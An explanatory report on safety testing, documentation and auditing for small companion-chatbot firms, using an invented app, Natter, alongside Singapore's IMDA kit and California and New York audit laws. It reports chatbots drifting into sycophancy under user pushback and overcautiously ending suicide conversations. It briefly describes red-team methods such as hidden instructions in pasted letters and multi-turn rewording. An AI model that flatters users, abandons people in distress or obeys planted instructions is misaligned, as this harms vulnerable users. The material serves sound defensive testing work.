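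The grid is also easy to game because, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out, the score depends on how finely the firm divides its hazards. If Natter's firm split the suicide hazard into missed slang, missed Spanish and missed hints, each would occur less often and might score 15, low enough to pass a rule that the combined hazard fails.

The same review still strongly recommends grids, partly because they are easy to use and let a firm compare very different risks. These advantages matter a lot to a firm of five. Krisper's alternative works for the suicide line, where the firm can multiply an expected number of users by a measured failure rate. It works much less well for dependence, which the firm can barely define or count, so a precise-looking number would be mostly invented. A reasonable compromise is to use the grid to decide what to look at first, write the actual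 numbers beside the scores wherever they exist, and decide separately on any hazard that could kill someone, whatever its score.

### Harms that a register misses

Natter's risk register lists dependence, but the firm has little to base the score on, because tests of single replies miss it. A model's behavior can also change within one conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested models in conversations where the user pushed back over ten turns. The models became more likely to adopt the user's view and to go along with what the user wanted at that moment, at the expense of the user's long-term goal.

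Asking users how they feel about an app may not show whether they are becoming dependent on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions and found that a chatbot's memory made no measurable difference to their regret about what they had shared, or to how appropriate and competent they found the chatbot. This gives some reassurance to a firm adding memory, but none of those measures covers dependence, and someone becoming dependent on an app may rate it highly.

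Natter's firm could release memory to 1,000 users first and watch for longer sessions, more late-night use and complaints from families. That would limit the damage if memory turned out badly. But the firm would learn little about rare events, because at OpenAI's rate only one or two of those users a week would show signs of suicidal planning.

Some harms are spread too thinly for any one firm to detect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found small effects on ordinary users, and argues that these could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of people. If an app led one user in a thousand to give up on a friendship, that would be half a million people among 500 million users, but only 20 at Natter, which could not distinguish them from the other users whose friendships ended that year.

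Under ISO/IEC 42005, firms should consider effects on society, and a firm can avoid designs that researchers have linked to such effects. But a firm can't measure these effects on its own, because that would take studies across many products, which regulators or universities are better placed to run.

### Who checks the firm's own marks?

Natter's founders choose the hazards, the scales, the scores and the rule for launching, and they earn nothing until they launch. When a score could be a 3 or a 4, and a 4 would delay the release by two months, even honest people tend to find reasons for the 3. California will not require outside audits of operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032, so firms of Natter's size will be checking their own risk assessments for years.

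Fear of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to score risks honestly. If a child is harmed, the assessment may become evidence, and Brinsa expects it to form part of the operator's defence against a claim that it ignored a foreseeable danger. A register full of 3s chosen for convenience would be a poor defence. But the same fear could lead a firm to write down less.

An outside reader helps more directly. In Shebl and colleagues' study, a consultant who had not been on the teams disagreed with some of their scores and noticed that they had left out allergy checks. Natter's firm could pay a clinician for half a day of similar review, and show the clinician the hazards before the scores so that the firm's ranking doesn't influence the clinician's. The clinician's view would not be final either, since clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies to people in distress agreed with one another only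 71% to 77% of the time. Where the clinician and the founders disagree, the firm should keep both scores in the register and plan for the higher one.

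## How does a firm test whether the application is safe enough?

Natter's risk register depends on guesses, such as the assumption that the app already responds properly to nine in ten suicidal users. Testing lets the firm replace some guesses with measurements. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo et al., 2025) argues that such tests should cover the finished application, not just the model.

Version 1.0 of Singapore's Starter Kit, which IMDA published in January 2026, sets out three steps for testing an app's safety. The firm first identifies the risks that matter for its app and sets a safety threshold for each. It then runs the tests. Finally, it analyses the results and decides whether to launch the app or fix it and test again.

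### The five risks

| Risk in the kit | How to test for it | A test for Natter |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask questions with known answers, and questions outside the app's subject | Ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller |
| Bias in decision making | Change one personal detail and compare the results | Send the same plea for help as a man and as a woman |
| Undesirable content | Record how often it appears and how hard it is to obtain | Ask about self-harm methods, directly and inside a story |
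| Data leakage | Try to extract sensitive information | Ask what other users have told Natter |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Try known attacks on the safeguards | Paste in a letter that contains hidden instructions |

For undesirable content and data leakage, IMDA also recommends checking whether the app is too cautious. Without this check, an app that refused every message would get a perfect score. If Natter ends the chat whenever someone mentions feeling low, the firm should count that as a failure too.

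A firm can test some of the five risks more thoroughly than others. IMDA suggests listing the common ways people will use the app, then asking which risks apply to each and whether a failure would be serious. It still advises a small test for the minor risks. Natter's firm also has to test for emotional dependence, a risk from its own register.

### Why there is no universal pass mark

IMDA lets each firm set its own thresholds because the same error matters more in some products than in others. A universal percentage would also mean little unless every firm used the same test. Natter might respond safely to 99% of polite questions but only 60% of determined attacks. If the law required 95% safe responses, firms would have a reason to write easy questions.

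IMDA offers two main ways to set a threshold. For severe or irreversible harms, it recommends a "hard gate", a threshold the app must meet however well it scores elsewhere. On high-stakes topics such as self-harm, the hard gate is zero failures on the benchmark. For less serious risks, the firm can compare the app with a person doing the same job, a similar app, the app's previous version or the bare model. If Natter does worse than the bare model on the same prompts, something the firm added is probably the cause.

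Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two. Its default threshold of 95% safe responses would allow 80 unsafe replies across the full set of 1,600 prompts, but even one failure on a high-stakes topic requires investigation.

The firm should set these thresholds in advance, as with the launch rule for its risk scores. IMDA allows changes after testing, in either direction, if the firm documents its evidence. For example, a firm might relax a threshold because another safeguard limits the harm. That is reasonable, but a firm in a hurry to launch could use this allowance to justify a weaker threshold, so somebody with no stake in the launch date should approve the change.

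### Testing the whole app, then its parts

If the finished app's results are poor, the firm tests individual parts to find the cause. It can test a part by itself, or switch it off and see how the whole app's results change.

Testing each part separately is useful even when the whole application passes its tests. Suppose Natter offers a helpline in every crisis test, but the firm tests the crisis detector alone and finds that it misses most messages written in slang. The model had been offering the helpline without the detector's prompt, which hid the fault. The supplier's next update could change that behaviour, and Natter would then start failing to offer the helpline to users who write in slang.

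### Benchmarks, red teams and model judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the replies. Its results are only as good as the match between its prompts and what users write. Natter's prompts should include misspelt, half-joking and indirect messages, and a clinician should help write them. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one, with additional unusual cases where the risk is higher.

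Public benchmarks save a firm work and let it compare its application with other products. IMDA recommends AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, to test for harmful content in Western contexts. But a fixed set of questions tests only for problems its writers thought of.

In red teaming, the testers adapt to what the app does. If Natter refuses a request, they might reword it, invent a story around it or build up to it over 20 messages. IMDA advises choosing testers to suit the purpose. Clinicians can recognise a subtly dangerous reply, engineers know common attacks, and ordinary users know how people like them talk. The work can be distressing, so the firm should limit how long anyone spends on it. The firm can also use a second model to write attacks, read the replies and try again.

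A firm can't infer from a red team's success rate how often ordinary users will meet a failure, because the testers are trying to cause one. A team may also find no failures because its testers aren't very good. A credible report therefore states who the testers were, how long they spent and what they tried.

The firm must then score these replies. Many firms have another model judge them against written criteria. This is fast, but IMDA warns that such judges can give different verdicts on different runs, favour longer answers and miss the same nuances as the app they are judging.

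The firm can check a model judge by asking a clinician to score a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of bad replies, because if only two in 100 are bad, a judge that passes everything will agree with the clinician 98% of the time. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic goal, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed with one another.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

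Much of the kit's advice comes from a pilot that IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists the pairings, six of which appear here.

| Application | Tester | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's public chatbot | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Harmful content, invented answers, needless refusals |
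| Synapxe's HealthHub AI assistant | AIDX | Content that could harm a user's wellbeing |
| Fourtitude's customer service chatbot | AIDX | Offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia |
| CheckMate, a scam and fact-checking service | Advai | Attackers getting it to label a scam as genuine |
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Fairly | Unfair bias by sex and race |
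| Changi General Hospital's medical report summaries | Softserve | Wrong facts or wrong advice on follow-up |

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes two kinds of test on the airport chatbot. PRISM Eval used an automated tool that generated thousands of attacks and refined them based on the chatbot's replies. Guardrails AI simulated a variety of users asking everyday and unusual questions, and model judges scored the answers. Both tests are useful because a chatbot that resists every attack may still give ordinary travellers wrong information, such as directions to the wrong terminal.

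At CheckMate, Advai started with public benchmarks for a quick overview. It then tried other methods, including 386 human-written prompts, some of which imitated scammers' tricks. IMDA concludes that these tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

Getting realistic test data was the hardest part for most participants, and 13 of the 17 organisations called it a major challenge. Testers used ready-made benchmarks on only five applications. Most testers used models as judges, usually with human reviewers to check them. The organisers found that firms underestimate how much of their experts' time this takes. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. A firm of five people could manage that before a major release, but probably not for every update.

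The pilot shows how firms test their applications but not how safe those applications were, because the organisers never asked for the results. Only five applications were for customers or the public, and none of those the organisers describe is a companion app.

IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) describes a follow-up programme that is open to new participants, keeps results confidential and offers no certification. A plan to accredit testing firms, reported in May by The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), may help customers more. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told the newspaper that many testers may run only public benchmarks or generic attacks, which he considers insufficient. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to EnterpriseSG's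 *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

### What a clean result proves

If Natter passes 300 crisis tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even lower. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

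If the failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the calculation can be shortened to p ≈ 3/n.

If Natter has 30 crisis conversations a week, or 1,560 a year, the bounds look like this:

| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
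|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 94 |
| 300 | 1% | 16 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 3 |
| 4,680 | 0.06% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, so the real number of failures may be much lower. A firm that tests 50 prompts, which meets IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic, can find common faults but may still miss rare ones.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and all the rewordings of a scenario pass or fail together, the firm has really run ten tests. The upper bound is then about 26%.
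- The test conversations resemble real ones. Clean results on explicit statements reveal little about hints.
- The judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound for 300 tests rises from 1% to 1.25%, or about 20 failures a year.
- The app doesn't change after the tests.
- Each of the 30 at-risk users has one crisis conversation a week.

After finding and fixing a failure, a firm needs new prompts to apply the rule again, because it has adjusted the app to the original 300.

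A firm needs about 92,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. In the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI put the number at about 10,000, and IMDA repeats that figure in the kit, but 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

### Testing the crisis detector

A crisis detector's sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it correctly leaves alone. Suppose Natter's detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity over a week. With 20,000 users, 30 of them at risk, the results would be:

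| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 200 | 227 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 19,770 | 19,773 |
| Total | 30 | 19,970 | 20,000 |

Only 27 of the 227 flags are right, or about 12%, because so few users are at risk.

A detector can have high accuracy and still have this problem. The detector classifies about 99% of users correctly, but one that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 99.85%. A firm buying a detector should therefore ask for its sensitivity and specificity separately.

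It should also check whether the percentages apply to users or to individual messages. The calculation above uses 99% specificity per user per week. If the detector instead had 99% specificity per message, and its errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If everyone sent that many, more than 12,000 users would see the helpline message needlessly.

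The firm can reduce false alarms by making the detector react only to stronger signs. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity stayed the same, only about 20 users would be wrongly flagged and 57% of flags would be right. But a stricter detector usually misses more people at risk, and having fewer false alarms doesn't justify that when a flag only displays a helpline.

A small test also gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the detector catches 45 of 50 at-risk messages, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. Natter's detector could therefore be missing from one to seven at-risk users a week.

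The model's own reply can still help users the detector misses. If the detector and the model each fail in one crisis in ten, both will fail in only one in 100 if their failures are independent. They may well not be, because a hint too vague for the detector may also be too vague for the model. The firm's earlier assumption of one failure in 50 leaves some room for this.

### Does "evidence-based" detection exist?

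Some state laws that require crisis protocols also set a standard for the methods operators use. California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This requirement appears in the section on annual reports to the state, so it is unclear whether it also covers the detector that runs during a chat. Oregon and Washington accept "evidence-based or reasonable methods", according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), so operators there have more choice.

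There may be no well-established method of suicide detection for a firm to adopt. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, knows of no highly accurate or universally validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Language models do well when someone states a suicide plan but are inconsistent with passive remarks. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately but had no thought of how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

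*Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection* cites 2025 work by Holley and colleagues in which earlier GPT models also had mixed success at identifying imminent suicide risk in synthetic psychiatric cases. Newer models may do better, but a firm can't assume that without testing them.

A workable reading of "evidence-based" is that the operator must have evidence for its own method, such as test results on realistic messages, including passive ones, that clinicians have labelled. A stricter reading would require something that may not exist. The laws don't set a minimum sensitivity, so no operator can be sure that its results are good enough. Regulators could help by publishing a test set and stating what they expect.

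The referral counts in the annual reports will also be a poor measure of how many users are suicidal. At the rates above, Natter would show the helpline about 11,800 times a year, but only about 1,400 of those times to someone at risk. The count would leave out any suicidal users whom the detector missed.

Detection also somewhat reduces users' privacy, because the operator has to infer their mental state from what they write to decide that someone may be suicidal. Hanson notes that Washington and Connecticut protect such inferences as health data. Each week, Natter could create records wrongly suggesting that about 200 people are suicidal.

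The harm a flag can do depends on what happens after it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) warned that nobody knew how often wellness checks prompted by technology companies' suicide predictions ended in involuntary hospitalisation. Natter can avoid much of this danger by showing the helpline straight away and storing only a weekly total. But if it deletes everything else, it can't find out which flags were wrong. It might ask some users for permission to keep their chats for testing, though people in distress may be the least likely to agree.

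Operators may also protect themselves by shutting down any conversation about suicide. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that legal pressure has led social media services to do this, pushing people towards places with less support. Natter's crisis tests should therefore check whether the application leaves out the helpline and whether it abandons someone who wants to talk.

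### Testing long conversations

The simplest safety test sends one message and scores one reply. It underestimates the risk in a long conversation even if every reply is equally reliable. If each reply has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, a conversation of 50 replies has about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure.

Some harms appear only across several replies. Suppose a user tells Natter every evening that she has skipped another dinner with friends, and gets a sympathetic reply each time. Each reply seems kind, but after 20 evenings they have helped make staying in feel normal. A judge that saw one reply at a time would have passed them all.

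IMDA recommends red teaming for such cases because most benchmarks use single messages. Natter's firm could have a second model play this user over 20 sessions, with memory switched on. A clinician would then read the entire exchange and answer questions the firm had prepared, such as whether Natter ever encouraged her to see her friends, whether it made her feel guilty for leaving, and whether it responded to a crisis as well in the last session as in the first.

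These tests take longer, so the firm will run fewer of them. In the 3/n rule, n is now the number of whole relationships tested, so 60 without a failure still leave an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. A simulated user also cannot become dependent, so the firm can find out whether Natter behaves in ways that might encourage dependence, but not how many real people would be affected.

### What monitoring after release adds

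After launch, the firm can see what people write, how their use changes over months and which problems its testers did not anticipate. Without reading chats, it can track possible signs of dependence, such as late-night use and longer sessions. These signs are ambiguous, because night-shift workers may also use the application late at night, but a sudden rise after an update would justify a closer look.

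Finding the crises that the detector missed is much harder. In the example, three of the 19,773 unflagged users each week are at risk. A reviewer who picked unflagged users at random would have to read the chats of about 6,600 people to find one of them, which would be slow and a serious intrusion on privacy. The firm would do better to review complaints, messages that scored just below the detector's threshold, and the earlier chats of people it flagged late.

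IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after any significant change, including a new model or system prompt, because fixing one fault can create another. Between changes, the firm can regularly run a small selection of the tests to see whether the app's behaviour has drifted. When users reveal a problem that the tests missed, the firm should add it to the test set. For example, if a user's slang defeats the detector in March, the firm should add new prompts with similar slang before the supplier replaces the model in June.

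## What must a firm write down, and what do auditors check?

A firm's own staff are the first to need its records. When Natter's supplier replaces the model in June, for example, staff can tell whether the app got worse only if somebody kept the March results. Regulators, corporate customers, auditors and courts may ask for the records later, and each will look for something different.

### The records and their readers

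| Record | What belongs in it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file | Hazards, scores, controls, and who decided to launch | Founders, auditors, perhaps a court |
| Test results | Prompts, thresholds, failures and the version tested | Engineers, corporate customers, auditors |
| Change log | Every change of model, system prompt, filter or memory, with its date | Engineers, auditors |
| Incident log | What went wrong, for how many people, and what the firm did | Staff, auditors, regulators |
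| Crisis protocol | How the app responds to signs of suicide or self-harm | The public, where a state requires publication |
| Annual crisis report | The number of crisis referrals and the procedures behind them | California's Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Technical documentation | How a high-risk system works and how the provider tested it | EU authorities and outside assessors |

Few firms need all seven by law. Natter admits only adults and isn't high-risk, so in California it mainly has to publish its crisis protocol and submit the annual report.

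From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 requires an operator to report to the state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and to describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The report must leave out personal information, and the state will post data from the reports online. The first report apparently covers 2026, so an operator that didn't start counting referrals in January 2026 is already missing data for it.

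Adam's Law requires additional records from operators that admit children. According to the text on GovBuddy, they must publish a child safety policy describing in general terms how the chatbot prevents and responds to harm. From 2028 they must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, and document the related design decisions. After certain emergencies, such as a suicide threat that led them to notify a parent, they must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. An operator that deletes chats quickly to protect privacy will need an exception for these cases. The Act doesn't mention a change log, but without one an operator would struggle to show that it assessed each substantial modification.

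The EU's technical documentation is the longest of these records, and only providers of high-risk systems need it. For the tutor that grades pupils, it would cover the system's purpose, design and data, the test results, human oversight, risk management, later changes, the standards the provider followed and its plan for monitoring after launch. The provider must prepare it before putting the system on the market and keep it for ten years. SMEs and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up under the AI Act. The form allows shorter answers but covers the same subjects, so these firms still need records of their tests.

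### A useful incident entry

A useless entry in Natter's incident log might read: "9 March. Chatbot gave an inappropriate reply. Fixed." Nobody could tell from this which version failed, whether other users had the same problem, or how the firm knows that the fix works. A good entry for the same invented incident would look more like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | At 23:10 on 8 March, an adult user mentioned a suicide plan in slang. Natter's character replied with a joke, and the app showed no helpline. |
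| How the firm found out | The user's sister complained at 09:40 on 9 March. She says the user is safe. |
| Version | App 4.2, system prompt 31, supplier's model of 2 March |
| Other users | Four others had used the phrase since 2 March. Two of them saw no helpline. |
| Cause | The detector didn't recognise the phrase. The old model usually offered a helpline anyway, but the new one doesn't. |
| Action | The firm added the phrase to the detector at 11:15 and sent the helpline number to all three users who had missed it. |
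| Retest | The app caught 37 of 40 new messages in similar slang. Three failures remain open. |
| Decision | A named founder kept the app running, revised the risk register and set another retest for 16 March. |

The firm could find the cause quickly because its change log showed a new model on 2 March. The entry leaves out the user's name and the conversation, which the firm should store separately under tighter access controls.

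Somebody could quote the three open failures in court, which is a good reason to close them quickly. A log full of incidents marked "fixed" would be little help to the firm's defence if the same fault came back.

### Three kinds of audit

In an audit, someone other than the team responsible checks whether a firm meets stated requirements. A firm that says "We've been audited" can therefore mean at least three things.

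| Subject of the audit | Typical evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Policies, interviews, training records, samples from the logs | A harmful app from a well-organised firm |
| Legal compliance | Settings, notices and documents, checked against each legal duty | Harms that the law doesn't mention |
| Product behaviour | Conversations with a named version of the app, scored against set criteria | Rare failures, slow harms, and anything that changes after the test |

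If Natter's firm hired one auditor of each kind after the March incident, the management-system auditor would see a thorough entry and a prompt correction, and would probably be satisfied. The compliance auditor would confirm that the firm has a crisis protocol and has published it. The product auditor would type slang into the app and find that it still misses some messages. All three findings can be correct, so a customer needs to know which kind of audit the firm had before relying on it.

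The auditor must also know enough about AI to ask good questions. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, and adds requirements about AI, including the competence of the people who carry out the audit and review its results. A national accreditation body can check whether a certifier meets these requirements.

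A certifier can sell certificates without being accredited, so a customer should check who accredited the certifier and for which standard. An auditor can also assess a firm's management system competently without ever chatting with Natter.

### California's child safety audits

Adam's Law makes audits compulsory for some operators. The signed text contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate law, AB 1405, determines which one applies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. It became law on 9 September 2026, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records, and should take effect on 1 January 2027. That would bring in the shorter version of the audit section, which works as follows:

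- **Who needs an audit:** operators that admit children and had at least $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. From 2032, smaller operators that admit children need one too.
- **When:** by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out later, and then every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.
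- **By whom:** an independent outside auditor, who must be on the state registry from 1 January 2029.
- **What the attorney general gets:** a summary from the operator within 30 business days. The attorney general can request the full report "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information.
- **What the public gets:** a high-level summary on the operator's website within 90 days.

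One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an audit done to comply with another law counts if its scope is substantially similar. The operator must keep the full report for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward.

Until 2032 the revenue threshold will exclude most companion app firms, because the whole category was earning only about $600 million a year on mobile in early 2026. Large companies that offer general assistants are much more likely to need an audit. But companion app revenue is growing fast, and an app owned by a large company could qualify because the threshold counts all of the operator's revenue.

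The audit mostly covers legal compliance and internal controls. The report has to describe the operator's policies, the testing behind its safeguards, any material departures from the law and the senior staff responsible. The auditor gets access to the necessary documents, although the operator can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The text doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot. An audit before launch is even more limited, because the auditor can't yet see whether the firm follows its policies.

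The trigger for an extra audit is also weak, because the operator can release a new memory feature without waiting for the next audit if its own risk assessment finds no increase in risk. The operator therefore has a reason to score the change favourably, much like the founders choosing between a 3 and a 4.

Earlier drafts were stricter. An April 2026 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes annual audits, and in a later California Legislature analysis, the operator sends the audit report itself to the attorney general. The shorter version of the final text also drops a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. Official summaries of the Act still mention that requirement, so a firm should read the section that will apply.

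### What happened in New York City

The best-studied AI audit law is New York City's Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023 and covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates. These employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

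In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 380 may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check such claims, so they can't tell an employer with no duty from one that ignores its duty. The researchers call this "null compliance".

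The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But according to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers may have found it safer to break the city's publication rule than to publish evidence that could be used against them in a discrimination lawsuit.

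Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. More than half of these audits showed a bad result, with at least one ratio below 0.8. But the data were often poor. One audit used randomly generated scores in place of real applicants' scores, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Missing data can change the result. If the earlier example also had 25 applicants of unknown sex, all of them might be women. If none of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32, and their impact ratio 0.64. If all 25 advanced, the rate would be 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. The audit would report 0.8 either way. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and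 sex, the share would be 28%.

The city didn't catch many of these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

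The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it was expanding its enforcement, including on decisions made with AI, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The law had some effect before that, since one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. Nobody knows whether its human recruiters are any fairer.

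### What carries over to chatbots

A consumer app would be harder to audit than a hiring tool. An auditor can count a hiring tool's results because each applicant either advances or doesn't. An auditor of Natter has to decide what makes a reply bad before counting the bad replies.

A California operator that bars children avoids the audit, so one with weak age checks might have thousands of child users without being audited. Adam's Law reduces this risk by requiring operators that bar children to publish how they determine users' ages, so outsiders can at least read the description and try the sign-up process.

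California also has an advantage over New York City because its attorney general receives a summary of every audit and can notice if a large operator that admits children sends nothing. But the summaries on operators' websites could still be hard to find or compare. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format. They also recommend keeping old versions, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address. California could do the same with the public summaries without releasing trade secrets.

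### Who pays the auditor?

The firm under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, who has an incentive to please the firm in order to be hired again. AB 1405 tries to limit this conflict of interest. A registered auditor may not have interests or relationships that would reasonably impair its independence, audit its own work, or assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee, helped run the audited system in the past year. Its staff can't negotiate for a job with the firm during the audit. An earlier draft also barred the auditor from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't.

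These standards apply to registered auditors, and registration becomes compulsory on the day the first audits are due. An operator that completes its audit in 2028 could therefore use an unregistered auditor. Adam's Law would still require that auditor to be independent, but the shorter version of its audit section doesn't explain what independence means.

A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the firm. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. California could try something similar, funded by a fee on large operators. A chatbot audit would be harder to recheck than a pollution reading, though, unless the auditor kept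 the exact prompts and the operator kept the old version running.

### Confidential reports

Businesses have good reason to keep parts of an audit private. In April 2026, a business coalition led by CalChamber listed the protection of sensitive information among its concerns about SB 1119 (*CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119*, 2026). A full report might also contain children's conversations or exact instructions for getting past a filter.

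Under the final text, however, the operator writes the summary for the attorney general. A responsible officer must attest that it's accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs cause to get the full report, and a bland summary may not provide it. If the auditor sent a summary directly to the attorney general, the operator couldn't soften the findings, and the rest of the report could stay confidential. The public summary could also state which version the auditor examined, whether the auditor tested it, and how many serious problems remain unresolved.

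### No agreed test

Two honest auditors can examine the same app and reach different conclusions. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules left much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors were lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found one that declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor failed anyone.

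The CalChamber coalition argued that "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child" is too subjective to audit, and that there aren't enough AI auditors. The first argument is persuasive for borderline conversations but much weaker for Adam's Law's default settings, since any competent auditor can check whether notifications are off and whether a session ends after an hour. The shortage of auditors may ease before 2029, but if inexperienced audit firms rushed into the market, they would need a common method even more.

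AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for companion chatbots. Audit reports must at least describe the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the auditors' evidence or access. SB 813, which Newsom signed on the same day, sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish assessment standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

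For companion chatbots, a shared audit method could start with a set of test conversations, scoring rules written with clinicians, and a requirement to report failures as well as the overall verdict. Some conversations would have to stay secret and change regularly, or operators would train their apps to pass them. Auditors would still disagree about hard cases, but readers could tell whether they had judged the app differently or asked it different questions.

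## How do small companies turn commitments into daily work?

For a firm to keep a promise to users, someone has to take charge of it, decide what the product must do, build and test that, and make sure later updates don't undo it. In a firm of five, one person may do all of this alongside another job. Auditors see the firm's promises and the records behind them, but whether users get what was promised depends on this daily work.

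### One promise at Natter

Suppose one of Natter's founders adds a sentence to the website: "Natter never pressures you to keep chatting." She means it, but at first nobody is responsible for keeping the promise. She assumes the engineers read the website, while they expect somebody to tell them if anything on it affects their work.

The engineers work from a list of tasks, as most small software teams do. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024) describes Scrum, the most widely used version of this method. The team keeps a long to-do list, called the backlog, and picks a few items to finish in the next two to four weeks. It then shows the results, discusses what went badly and picks the next items. The team will schedule work on the founder's promise only if someone adds it to the backlog.

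The promise is also too vague to build, because an engineer couldn't tell when the job was finished. The team has to rewrite it as statements that somebody can check. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, describe the same process for the EU's AI Act, in which a firm breaks a legal duty down into testable requirements and links each one to evidence. Natter's version might look like this:

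| Requirement | Check before each release | Owner |
|---|---|---|
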